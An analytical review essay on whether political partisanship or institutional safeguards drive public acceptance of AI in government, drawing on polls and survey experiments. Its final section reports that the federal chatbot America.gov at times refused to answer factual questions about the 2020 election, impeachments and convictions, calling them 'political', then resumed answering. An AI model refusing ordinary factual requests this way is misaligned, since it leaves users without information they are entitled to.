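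The link between political leaning and views of AI also differs by country. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that people who think of AI as a substitute for workers were more likely to have voted Republican in the United States, but more likely to have voted for the left-wing New Democratic Party in Canada. In the United States, average support for AI development among Republicans overtook that among Democrats in December 2024, the month after Trump won the presidency, according to *Support for AI Development* (2024). Research on AI in government, summarised by King's College London, found that attitudes were neither fixed nor politically aligned, and that people became less supportive when they learned about risks such as racial bias. There may be no general answer to which side likes algorithms more.

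### The Heartland/Rasmussen poll

One widely reported poll seems to show that young conservatives are especially keen on government by AI. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), 41% of 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 said they would support giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions, while 49% would oppose it. The pollsters surveyed them by telephone and online between October 31 and November 2, 2025. Support was 55% among self-described conservatives, according to the Heartland Institute's *Heartland/Rasmussen Poll* (2025).

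The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll, and its Glenn C. Haskins Emerging Issues Center conducted it with the polling company Rasmussen Reports. The published question-by-question results instead name StoppingSocialism.com as Rasmussen's partner. Donald Kendal, who directs the center, called the results "stunning" and warned of an "AI strong man mentality" among the young. Heartland was therefore not hoping for a high number as an AI company might, though a think tank that warns about such a danger also benefits from finding it.

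The wording probably raised support. Before asking about AI, the pollsters told respondents that "many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness" of government officials, agencies and politicians (Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2025). The proposal also began with "If AI continues to improve", and respondents heard no opposing argument. In another question, 35% supported letting AI control all of the world's largest militaries. Because such different and drastic proposals attracted similar support, some respondents may have been agreeing with whatever the pollster suggested.

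Even taken at face value, the 55% support among conservatives is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a neutral alternative to the other party. Trump was president and Republicans controlled Congress, so liberals should have been the ones looking for an alternative. Heartland's announcement gives no figure for liberals, but if conservatives made up a third of the sample, for example, support among everyone else would have averaged about 34%.

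A defender of the view could reply that conservatives distrust career officials even under a Republican president, and that the question mentioned agencies as well as politicians. That may be true, but the defender would then have to explain separately whom each side considers to be in charge. Kendal's own, simpler explanation is that many young people think institutions are so broken that AI could hardly make things worse, and someone can feel that way about both parties at once.

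### AI next to the other side's messengers

A study of news tests more directly whether people prefer AI to the other party. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) expected that people would, partly because participants in earlier studies had associated automated news with less prejudice and political bias. They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented social media posts with headlines. The posts were attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious "AI News", which supposedly published stories written by AI without human involvement. For each pair, respondents chose the headline they trusted more and the one they would rather read.

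Respondents strongly preferred outlets from their own side, as the researchers had expected. But they judged AI news as negatively as news from the opposing side, both on trust and on willingness to read, although the researchers had predicted that AI would rank higher. This was true for both divisive and ordinary topics, regardless of respondents' prior views of AI.

This result is consistent with *Ad Machina*. Having an out-partisan in charge can make AI more attractive than it was before, but not more attractive than the out-partisan. Citizens also have less choice than news readers, since they can't pick their own Fed chair the way a reader can go back to a favourite outlet. Still, *Ad Machina* does not show that people would rather have AI than the other party's officials.

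Research described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) found that AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source. A neutral machine should have had more of an advantage among conservatives, many of whom have accused human fact-checkers of liberal bias.

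### An AI with no owner

The main objection to the neutral-alternative view is that respondents were asked to imagine an AI that nobody had made and nobody controlled. A real system for setting interest rates would have a developer, and someone would choose the model, decide how much unemployment to accept in exchange for lower inflation, and have the power to overrule or replace the system. If a president from the other party appoints that person, a voter who wanted to avoid an out-partisan official would still be subject to the decisions of one, but in a less visible role.

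Naming an AI's developer could remove much of its appeal as a neutral alternative. Chen found that people avoid AI from out-partisan developers, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found a related effect on AI in government. After their strongest warning that ChatGPT was biased against the respondent's party, support for politicians using AI to gather policy information fell by 0.24 standard deviations. That warning combined a picture of Sam Altman with a claim about biased training data, so the effect of the developer alone is unknown. The study is still some of the best evidence that AI can lose its neutral reputation, and DiGiuseppe also helped to produce the best evidence for the neutral-alternative view.

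A better experiment would vary the official's party and the developer's reputation at the same time. Suppose that, when the AI's developer is unnamed, having an official from the other party raises support for AI from 30% to 38%. The researchers also test a named developer that respondents associate with the other party. If support rises from 22% to 30% in that case, people like the AI less but still see it as an alternative to the official. If it stays at 22% under both officials, the appeal depended on not knowing who made the AI. This experiment would need about 10,000 people to be as precise as a study of one effect with 2,500, because it compares two effects.

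AI might pass this test, because a developer with some ties to the other party may still seem less partisan than an official that party appointed. But AI may not initially seem equally neutral to both parties. Among the people DiGiuseppe and Robison did not warn, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. ChatGPT may therefore be a less convincing alternative for Republicans who want to avoid a Democratic official than for Democrats who want to avoid a Republican one.

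## The view that institutions and safeguards matter more than party

Supporters of the institutional view argue that people judge government AI mainly by who uses it, on whom, for what purpose and under how much human control. A claimant who learns that software helped reject their application, for example, will probably want to know whether anyone read the file, what the software looked for and how to appeal. Supporters think these questions matter more than who runs the agency or who built the model.

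People had opinions about the police, the courts and the tax office before these institutions used AI, so they may well judge a new system by the institution that runs it. Safeguards should also appeal to both parties, because Republicans and Democrats have the same reason to want a wrong decision corrected. In 2020, the British government withdrew an algorithm for setting exam grades after a public outcry (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026, *Support for AI in Public Administration*). A pupil with an unfair grade had reason to object whichever party was in power. Critics accused the algorithm of bias because it took schools' past results into account (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024, *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*).

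If the view is right, changing the agency, the task or the safeguards should affect acceptance of AI advice more than a person's party does. Each change should also move acceptance in the same direction among supporters of both parties.

### Sheriffs and the FBI

The best-known test is a preregistered survey experiment on policing that Schiff, Schiff and colleagues describe in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*. Between November 2021 and January 2022, they asked 4,198 Americans to imagine a law enforcement agency considering an AI tool. The researchers randomly varied whether the agency was the local sheriff's office or the FBI, whether the tool predicted where crime would occur or reviewed cases for misconduct by officers, and whether the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. Every version also warned that such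 tools might make errors and violate privacy.

Respondents trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale (0.24 standard deviations). They were also somewhat more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to share their data with it. But support for the plan itself was only 0.07 points higher for the sheriff, a difference that could be due to chance, and it averaged slightly below the neutral midpoint for both agencies.

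The other two facts had no detectable effect overall. Respondents were about as willing to let AI watch the public as to let it watch the police. An agency's admission that it lacked expertise changed support by only 0.02 points, which fits poorly with the view that people want competent agencies. The wording may partly explain this, since the agency added that it hoped to have the expertise in future, and some respondents may have given it credit for honesty.

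The differences by party are much larger. Republicans trusted the sheriff more than the FBI by 0.64 points and strong Republicans by 0.58, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less, by 0.09. The effect of the agency therefore differed by 0.67 points between strong Republicans and strong Democrats, two and a half times its average size. This analysis was exploratory, but differences this large are hard to attribute to searching through subgroups.

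Party also mattered for support. Strong Democrats gave the misconduct tool 3.08 out of 5 and strong Republicans gave it 2.58. For crime prediction the scores were 2.99 and 2.70. As one might expect, Republicans preferred predicting crime and Democrats preferred reviewing officers, but Democrats supported both tools more than Republicans did, even though they felt about 16 points cooler towards the police on a 100-point scale. Age, education or something else may account for part of these gaps, but they are several times larger than the effect on support of replacing the FBI with a sheriff.

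Schiff and colleagues point out that most American sheriffs identify as Republicans. Republican respondents may have trusted the sheriff as a neighbour, as a fellow Republican, or as an alternative to a federal agency under a Democratic president. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but comparing the FBI with a city police chief, whose office has different political associations, would help.

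### What the AI is for

Evidence on how support for AI varies by task is more favourable to the institutional view. Pickering and colleagues surveyed people in the United Kingdom and Japan and found them fairly open to AI that handles routine administration, but less supportive when decisions were complex or required discretion. An earlier Japanese experiment, which Biały and colleagues review, similarly found that people trusted chatbots more with simple, structured services. GOV.UK Chat would benefit from this pattern more than Nevada's appeals tool, which has to weigh evidence from a hearing.

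British and Japanese respondents agreed more about tasks than about politics, with attitudes more ideologically divided in the United Kingdom. In both countries, people who trusted the government were more accepting of AI in administration, so party could affect acceptance through trust without showing up as a party effect. Someone who trusts the government only when their own party runs it might accept its use of AI only then, too.

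Public acceptance of government AI also depends on the reason given for using it. Sidhu and colleagues asked 16,911 people in Canada and 15 European countries whether each of eight reasons was acceptable. Sixty-four percent accepted reducing fraud against the government, while 47% accepted making decisions faster. Whether people placed themselves on the left or right had no discernible effect on how many reasons they accepted.

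Right-wing respondents were more accepting of reasons based on efficiency, and left-wing respondents of reasons based on fairness, such as keeping officials' biases out of decisions. These differences cancelled out in the total, which is why the overall result seems to show that politics doesn't matter. A finance minister who promises savings and a welfare minister who promises equal treatment could therefore win different supporters for the same software.

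*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines how people want governments to regulate AI and reports no effect of ideology in seven countries. In its conjoint experiment, an emphasis on safety changed the chance that respondents chose a set of rules by 12 percentage points, roughly four times as much as the other features did. Respondents preferred government to private authority over AI in policing, but had no clear preference in the workplace. The study does not address whether people accept AI advice from governments, and people can want AI regulated for reasons that have little to do with whether they would follow its advice.

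### AI that decides and AI that advises

In Germany in 2019, Starke and Lünich ran an early test of whether human control matters, using an experiment on the European Union's budget. When politicians decided alone, people's sense that citizens had a say averaged only 1.90 on a five-point scale. It was 0.49 points lower, or about half a standard deviation, when AI decided alone, and 0.26 points lower when politicians chose among an AI's suggestions. People seem to have felt that even advisory AI reduced the little influence they thought they had.

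The mixed arrangement did better on everything else. Respondents found it as fair and appropriate as the existing process and were just as willing to accept its decisions, whereas AI deciding alone scored about 0.35 points lower on both. All three groups saw the same budget, so the lower acceptance came from how the decision was made. The respondents were unpaid volunteers, mostly with a degree or similar qualification, and Starke and Lünich reported no results by party or ideology.

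Later studies broadly support the view that people want a human involved. A 2023 Belgian experiment, also in the review by Biały and colleagues, suggested that human involvement and a way to appeal could improve citizens' views. Pickering and colleagues discuss earlier research in Japan, where telling people that humans remained involved raised their trust in the results.

In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United Kingdom to choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable, but accuracy and cost had much larger effects. Appeals, transparency, data privacy and the absence of private companies also increased acceptance.

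The one exception was parking permits, where respondents wanted less human input when officials had wide discretion. Perhaps they feared that an official would play favourites, which a fixed rule makes harder.

Horvath and colleagues had also expected people to mind an inaccurate system less if officials were closely involved, but they found little evidence of this. An agency therefore can't assume that an official's signature will make people accept a tool with a poor record. The researchers found only limited differences between individuals, but they set out to test knowledge of AI and readiness to adopt new technology, not party.

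People also respond to a human reviewer's identity. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, 2022) reports an American conjoint experiment on welfare applications in which respondents of all races preferred a trained Black woman as the reviewer. When no Black official was available, Black respondents had no clear preference between AI and other officials. Overall, respondents thought AI was more efficient than officials but less able to treat people equitably.

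Using AI may make the official's identity more important. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations* reports Norwegian survey experiments in which people sometimes wanted officials to be more like themselves if the officials used AI. If this preference extends to politics, human review meant to reassure everyone could make people care more about the reviewer's party. Nobody seems to have tested this.

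### Hearing about the benefits and the risks

The largest effects in this literature come from telling people what can go wrong. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat government AI as a problem of delegation, in which citizens hand a task to an agent they can't fully watch or control. They identify three risks: nobody can assess how the AI reaches its decisions, the state becomes too dependent on the AI to stop using it, and citizens can't effectively contest its decisions.

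They tested these ideas in a preregistered experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three scenarios, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail. In each scenario, humans did the work, AI did it with clear benefits, or AI did it with the same benefits and one of the three risks.

Reading only about AI's benefits raised people's trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 (0.36 standard deviations), but it also increased their sense that they were losing control over government decisions (0.25 standard deviations). They were also less likely to want the state to use more AI: 23% did, compared with 45% of those who read about human officials.

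When a risk was added, trust fell below its level in the human scenario. The sense of lost control, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 4.14 with human officials to between 5.36 and 5.43, an increase of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. About two-thirds of participants then wanted less AI. The three risks had similar effects, and the pattern held for tax, welfare and bail.

In the tax version of these scenarios, the text on contesting decisions described officials as "a mere rubber stamp" and the system as "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Participants were reacting to hostile descriptions of a system that had already gone wrong as much as to a risk. The comparison without risks favoured AI, since the human scenario emphasised delays and careless mistakes while the AI scenario had none.

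Wuttke and colleagues described safeguards that were missing or had failed, so their results also do not measure the value of adding safeguards. People may be outraged to learn that nobody checks an AI's decisions but only mildly reassured to learn that somebody does, because they had already assumed it. The modest effect of human involvement in the British permit study would fit this explanation.

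Wuttke and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the British population on political affiliation, but they did not report effects by party. Each participant judged three scenarios and the data are public, so researchers should be able to estimate party differences without a new survey.

### Experience of an algorithmic boss

If institutions and safeguards matter most, people might warm to AI after it treats them well and turn against it after it treats them badly. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this with more than 1,500 American workers, in research described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). The workers did paid online tasks in early 2023. Either an algorithm or a member of staff decided whether they got the better-paid task, although everyone did the same work.

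Several days later, in a survey that seemed to come from another employer, the workers said whether they would support using algorithms instead of humans for public decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. Having had an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on their answers, even among workers it had turned down. The experience did affect workers in other ways, as those whom the algorithm assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort.

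The expert comments that the workers were asked to rate had more influence. These were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. Reading about AI's benefits made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and reading about its risks made them 8 points less likely. Neither had much effect on their views on using AI for parole, where opposition was already strongest.

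Workers who had been sceptical of AI also became more favourable after reading positive comments, which one would not expect from motivated reasoning. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly before the experiment, and Margalit and Raviv did not report separate effects for each party. They suggest that people were open to information partly because AI in government had not yet become a partisan issue. That was a reasonable description in early 2023, when only 15% of participants were familiar with ChatGPT, but it may already be out of date. The experiment is also a poor model of an agency withholding unemployment benefits, because the employer withheld only a two-dollar bonus.

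### Who gets the blame

Human control is a weaker safeguard if officials can avoid blame by following an algorithm's advice. Some legal scholars fear that a judge who follows the advice will escape blame for mistakes, while one who rejects it will be blamed more. Officials would then have good reason to follow the advice whatever they thought of it.

Researchers tested this fear on three samples totalling nearly 4,200 Americans. Respondents read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison, and the driver then killed a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge had decided alone, followed an algorithm's advice or rejected it. In the first two samples, some respondents instead read about advice from a probation officer, or from both an officer and an algorithm.

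Following the algorithm's advice did not protect the judge from blame. In the first two samples, following it increased blame by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and rejecting it increased blame by about 6. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. In the third sample the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that the algorithm had little effect on blame. It also did not affect whether respondents would vote for the judge.

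Respondents seem to have expected judges to think for themselves; as some put it, "they hold the office". Those who thought the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgment also blamed the judge more, although this result was not very robust. A Nevada referee who signs a bad AI draft would probably get no sympathy for trusting it.

In the first two samples, the extra blame was greater among people who identified more strongly as Republicans. The coefficient was about 4 points when the judge followed the algorithm and 3 when the judge rejected it, or around half the average effect of the advice. If the coefficient represents one step on a longer scale of party identification, the gap between the strongest partisans would be larger. Trust in experts mattered more than party. In the third sample, when the judge rejected the advice, the people who trusted experts most blamed the judge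 about 33% more than those who trusted them least.

### Safeguards and party compared

The studies use different outcomes, so the figures below can show only roughly how large the effects are.

| Study | Effect of institution, task or safeguard | Effect of party or ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, US | Sheriff instead of FBI: trust up 0.24 standard deviations | The sheriff's advantage differs by about 0.6 standard deviations between strong Republicans and strong Democrats |
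| Starke and Lünich, Germany | AI alone instead of politicians: sense of having a say down about 0.5 standard deviations | None reported |
| Wuttke and colleagues, UK | Risks described: sense of lost control up 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations | None reported |
| Sidhu and colleagues, 16 countries | Reducing fraud 17 points more acceptable than faster decisions | None overall, but left and right prefer different reasons |
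| Worker panel, US | Information: support up 12 points or down 8 on one policy | No significant party gap beforehand; no separate effects reported |
| Judge experiments, US | Following AI advice: blame up 9 points out of 100, but not clearly in the third sample | Coefficient of 4 points for stronger Republican identification |

The two studies with the largest effects of human control, from Germany and Britain, report no results on party. The study that most directly compares an institutional factor with party, on policing, finds that party matters more. This does not show that party generally outweighs safeguards, because the policing experiment did not vary any safeguards. A sheriff's office is an institution, but not a safeguard like a right of appeal, and these studies give no sign that Republicans and Democrats want opposite things from an appeal.

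Comparing effects across studies gives the institutional view more support. DiGiuseppe and colleagues probably found that an out-partisan Fed chair raised support for AI by 0.45 standard deviations. Wuttke and colleagues found an effect nearly twice as large when they described a failed safeguard in Britain. But they described a whole system going wrong, while the Fed experiment changed one fact about the chair. The two studies also measured different attitudes in different countries.

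### Experiments that never mention a party

A more basic objection is that most of these designs could not have detected the effects that the partisan view predicts, because none of them told respondents which party ran the agency or what politics the AI's developer had. The British tax scenario mentioned a manufacturer that refused to reveal how it had trained the AI, but did not name the company or give its politics. Horvath and colleagues varied whether a private company was involved, but not which company.

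Similar responses from Democrats and Republicans to an unlabelled system are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a labelled one. Researchers have found effects when they supplied a label, by naming the president who appointed the Fed chair or the politics of a developer. Sidhu and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had examined whether support for government algorithms varied with political affiliation.

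Defenders of the institutional view can reasonably reply that, for routine services, an experiment without labels may be closer to what people experience than one that mentions party in its first sentence. A tax helpline does not tell callers the party of the minister in charge, and a SNAP recipient may never learn that software scored their case, let alone who made it. The reply is weaker for policing, where respondents appear to have made political associations without being prompted, and for any system whose developer is in the news.

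Party could also affect whether people believe in a safeguard. Someone who distrusts the officials in charge may doubt that they will read the file, or that an appeal to their colleagues will be fair. Suppose a promise of human review raises acceptance by 12 points among supporters of the governing party and by 4 among its opponents. If the two groups were the same size, researchers who ignored party would report a gain of 8 points and miss that the promise had also widened the gap in acceptance between the groups by 8 points.

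## Whether trust depends on which party governs

When a party loses an election, its supporters must deal with a government that answers to people they voted against. They might welcome an AI system in a benefits office as a way around those people. *Ad Machina* suggests this, since it found that Americans became more willing to let AI set interest rates once they linked the Fed chair to the other party. But the losing party's supporters might instead reject the system as the new government's tool, because the agency chooses it, writes its instructions and can change them quickly.

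How much trust in an agency's AI changes with the governing party depends largely on how independent the AI seems. Suppose a Democrat thinks that a federal official would treat her fairly 80% of the time under a Democratic president and 40% under a Republican one, and that an AI outside the government's control would do so 60% of the time. She thinks the agency's AI is equally likely to be independent or to do whatever the officials would do. She should then expect fair treatment from the AI 70% of the time under the Democrat, halfway between 80 and 60, and 50% under the Republican, halfway between 40 and 60. When the Republican takes over, her trust in the AI falls by 20 percentage points, but her trust in the official falls by 40, so she goes from trusting the AI 10 points less than the official to trusting it 10 points more.

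So people can trust a government's AI less after losing an election and still prefer it to the government's officials. A poll showing this fall in trust would not refute *Ad Machina*, which was about replacing an official with AI. The election would not change the Democrat's trust in the AI if she were certain it was independent, but if she were certain it was a tool, her trust would fall by the full 40 points and using AI would not help her avoid partisan distrust.

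### Federal information under Biden and Trump

Pollsters do not appear to have asked Americans about AI advice from federal agencies under both a Democratic and a Republican president. The nearest substitute is trust in what those agencies tell the public. *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,036 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and USAFacts, a nonpartisan group that publishes government data. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 26% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats had at least moderate trust in federal agencies as a source of information about the government. By the summer of 2026, under Donald Trump, 49% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats did. Democrats had gone from 46 points ahead of Republicans to 8 points behind.

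The margin of error is about 6 points for each party, so the margin for the difference between them is about 9 points. The Republican lead in 2026 could therefore be due to chance. The 54-point movement is too large to be due to chance, since its margin would be only about 12 points if the 2024 figures were similarly precise.

The slides' summary page describes these as people with "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust, but the AP-NORC (2026) press release gives the correct threshold, which is at least a moderate amount. The error hides a difference between the parties. Only 9% of Republicans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in 2026, compared with 8% two years earlier, so nearly all of their increase was in moderate trust. The share of Democrats with a great deal or quite a bit of trust fell from 30% to 12%. Having their own president in office seems to have made Republicans less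 suspicious of federal agencies, but not enthusiastic about them.

In 2020, near the end of Trump's first term, 56% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans had at least moderate trust, so trust was not highest in the president's party then either. Republicans have since returned almost exactly to their 2020 level, while Democrats are 15 points below theirs under the same president. If 2020 is a fair guide to Democrats' trust under a Republican president, the president's party accounts for about half of their 31-point fall since 2024, and something about Trump's second term accounts for the rest. This estimate is rough because 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic.

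Many things could explain the other half. *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) reports that thousands of federal employees, including many statisticians, have lost or left their jobs, and experts have warned about the quality of the data. The administration has also changed long-standing vaccination advice and withdrawn a scientific finding behind federal climate policy. A Democrat who trusts a statistic less because fewer statisticians worked on it is not being partisan. But independents should have noticed the same decline in quality, and their trust in agencies rose from 37% to 41%. Independents may have paid less attention, or Democrats may have been more willing to believe the worst.

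The party gap also depends on the subject. Sixty percent of Democrats had little or no trust in federal information about crime, compared with 32% of Republicans. On vaccines, the share was about six in ten among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Only 29% of Republicans strongly trusted official certifications of election results, barely more than in 2024, even though their party now held the White House. State and local officials certify elections, and Trump had spent the previous months repeating his claims of fraud in the 2020 election, so Republicans may well have believed him over the officials.

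More Republicans trust federal information under Trump than did under Biden, even though more of them also think the president influences it. The share who think the president's political beliefs have a great deal or quite a bit of influence on the information rose from 45% under Biden to 55% under Trump. Republicans apparently don't mind political influence from their own side, which complicates any effort to build trust by showing that an agency's AI is free of it. Yet only 12% of Americans told AP-NORC that they would be very likely to consider information factual because it came from someone they agreed with politically, while 39% said this of a nonpartisan source. Either people are less partisan about facts than the trust figures suggest, or they don't recognise their own partisanship.

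People who distrust federal agencies may not trust AI more. AI chatbots were the least trusted of the 15 sources in the survey, with 29% of adults having at least moderate trust in them for information about the government, compared with 44% for federal agencies. These figures are for chatbots in general, most of which are commercial, and the published results do not break them down by party.

The 2024 and 2026 polls also sampled different people, and party membership can change. Someone who came to trust the Trump administration may have started calling themselves a Republican. Trust among Republicans would then rise even if nobody's trust had changed because of who governed. This is unlikely to explain the whole 54-point change in two years, but it could explain some of it.

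### Trust in AI and its regulators

In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. More Democrats than Republicans trusted the European Union to do so (54% versus about a third). Republicans therefore weren't more trusting of regulators in general. They may have favored the regulator their own party ran, or preferred American rules to European ones.

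Testing whether the change of president mattered requires surveys from before and after it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers from 2024 and February 2026. The table lists these answers with the figures on federal information and the reputation scores from Axios.

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 | Movement of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderate trust in federal agencies' information (AP-NORC) | Republicans 26%, Democrats 72% | Republicans 49%, Democrats 41% | 54 points |
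| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | Republicans 70%, Democrats 54% | Republicans 61%, Democrats 74% | 29 points |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew) | Republicans 60%, Democrats 59% | Republicans 53%, Democrats 65% | 13 points |
| OpenAI's reputation score (Axios) | 1 point higher among Republicans | 12 points higher among Republicans | 11 points on the score |

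In every row, Republicans became more favourable relative to Democrats. But an election doesn't change who runs AI companies, so the shift in the third row needs another explanation, which may also have affected opinions of the government's ability to regulate AI. If Democrats had simply become less favourable towards AI in general, a fair estimate of the part that concerns the government would be 29 minus 13, or 16 points. That is probably too low, because several AI companies have become closer to the Trump administration, and some of the shift against companies may itself be a reaction to who governs.

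The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while a Democrat was president, and then to 51% in June 2025. Trump's return to office cannot have caused the earlier and larger part of that increase. Among Republicans, the share fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, which fits his return better, though the decline could have begun before the election.

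The change was limited even among Republicans, 61 percent of whom still had little or no confidence in a government run by their own party to regulate AI. Confidence in regulation may also differ from trust in advice, since a Republican who thinks the federal government is too slow to control AI companies may still be happy to take a government chatbot's advice about a passport.

Nvidia, Meta and X also have widening party gaps in reputation. Age could explain some of the figures on companies, since Axios notes that younger voters, who lean left, are anxious about losing entry-level jobs to AI. John Gerzema, the head of The Harris Poll, gives a more political explanation. He says Americans long saw big technology companies as progressive, but the AI firms, except Anthropic, have "all shifted to the right". If Gerzema is right, Democrats may now associate a federal agency that buys from one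 of these firms with the Republican Party through its supplier as well as through the president.

These opinions have had little effect on how people use AI at work. Democrats were still using it there more than Republicans in early 2026, a gap that Bloom and Makridis attribute largely to education and occupation. By then, however, a 4.2-point gap had appeared between the parties in how likely people thought AI was to displace them from their jobs. There had been no clear gap through 2025. Beliefs about AI may be dividing by party before behaviour does.

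### What happened to trust in the Federal Reserve

The polls on AI cover only one change of president, and too much else changed at the same time to isolate its effect. There is a longer record of trust in the Federal Reserve, which is also a useful comparison because it is formally independent of the president, as many people would want an AI adviser to be.

Binder and colleagues analysed Gallup's April polls from 2001 to 2023, with nearly 23,000 respondents. Supporters of the president's party were 24 percentage points more likely than independents to have a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the Fed chair, while supporters of the opposing party were 4 points more likely. The 20-point gap between the two parties was about twice the effect of having a college degree.

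That gap has also grown, despite the Fed's formal independence. It was about 16 points from 2001 to 2008, 20 points from 2009 to 2019, and 31 points from 2020 to 2023. Most of the growth came from supporters of the party out of power, who used to be slightly more confident than independents and are now less confident.

Partisan trust in the Federal Reserve shifted even though Jerome Powell led it under both Trump and Biden. In a separate University of Michigan survey, Republicans trusted the Fed more than Democrats did under Trump, and less under Biden. High inflation under Biden may also have affected trust, but it is hard to attribute the change to who ran the Fed. A chatbot could similarly lose one party's trust and gain the other's when the government changes, even if its developer, instructions and sources stay the same.

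This pattern did not hold in early 2025. Binder and colleagues surveyed people shortly before and shortly after Trump's second inauguration, and both times Republicans trusted the Fed less than Democrats did. Republicans were also less confident that it was independent. The researchers suggest that inflation had done lasting damage to the Fed's reputation among Republicans, or that Republicans had become more sceptical of expert institutions whoever was president.

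It may just have been too early, since respondents still associated the economy with Biden. But The Daily Beast reported that only 34% of Republicans approved of Powell in a Gallup poll from December 2025. By then, Trump had spent months insulting Powell and calling on him to resign. Approval of a chair is not the same as trust in the institution, and Binder and colleagues found no sign that Trump's attacks on the Fed in 2019 had changed the party gap. Still, Republicans evidently did not come to see the Fed as theirs just because a Republican was president. They may need to see that the president is on good terms with an institution before their trust in him extends to it.

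Survey evidence on the Fed also suggests that people may not accurately predict how they would feel under a different government. In an April 2024 survey that Binder and colleagues describe, Republicans expected to trust the Fed more if Trump won, and Democrats expected to trust it less. After Trump won, Republicans still trusted the Fed less than Democrats did. Democrats' answers about whether they would trust a federal chatbot under a Democratic president could be just as misleading.

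Binder and colleagues gave some respondents information about how the Fed works and who appoints its leaders, but this also did little to close the party gap in trust.

### A federal chatbot that contradicted the president

A president's own administration can also produce an AI system that contradicts him. On September 29, 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about federal services. The Express Tribune's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026) reports that Joe Gebbia, an Airbnb co-founder and now the government's chief design officer, led the project, and that at the launch Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to integrate their websites with the chatbot.

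Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, describes Google as the technology partner for America.gov. The chatbot draws on more than 29,000 official sources, shows users which ones it has used, and does not require an account. According to the site, it is politically neutral and gives no campaign or party information. It runs on both Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, so anyone judging America.gov by its makers would have to consider the Trump administration, Google and Musk together.

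Journalists soon asked it about politics. It answered that Biden had won the 2020 election by 306 electoral votes to 232, citing the National Archives (Katz, 2026, *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election*). It also answered that fraud had not changed the result, that recent warming came largely from human emissions, and that the Constitution allowed nobody to be elected president more than twice. It called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a year after Trump had ordered the department's rebranding as the Department of War. All of these answers conflicted with things Trump had said or wanted.

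Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reported that the chatbot then began refusing questions while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked a second question about the 2020 election, it replied that it could not answer "political questions", and it gave the same reply to questions about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. The next day, it answered a question about fraud in 2020 with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

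The refusals affected only some users and were temporary. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, the Axios reporter Avery Lotz (2026) describes being unable, at about 9:15 that morning, to get an answer about the election, the attack on the Capitol or Barack Obama's birthplace, while a colleague in Arkansas still got the answer that Biden had won. By late afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again. The chatbot still contradicted Trump on inflation that day. Asked whether the country had seen its worst inflation ever under Biden, it cited official price data and answered no.

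### Why the answers changed

Fortune's headline on Weissert's report blamed the White House for the refusals, but the report did not establish whether anyone had changed the chatbot's behaviour. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. When Axios asked the General Services Administration about the chatbot's restrictions, the federal agency did not immediately respond. No official explanation or systematic test seems to have appeared since.

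David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question about an election may be so close to a model's threshold for "too political" that it is answered sometimes and refused at other times by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle such questions differently. And the site stores some answers for up to two hours, so a user may receive a reply written earlier.

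Chance alone is not a very convincing explanation. Lotz got three refusals out of three, and an editor who asked the same questions got refusals too. If each reply had been an independent coin toss, all six would be refusals less than 2% of the time. Stored answers could explain the pattern, because the editor may have received copies of replies that the system had already written for someone else. The use of two models could also explain it, if only one of them tended to refuse.

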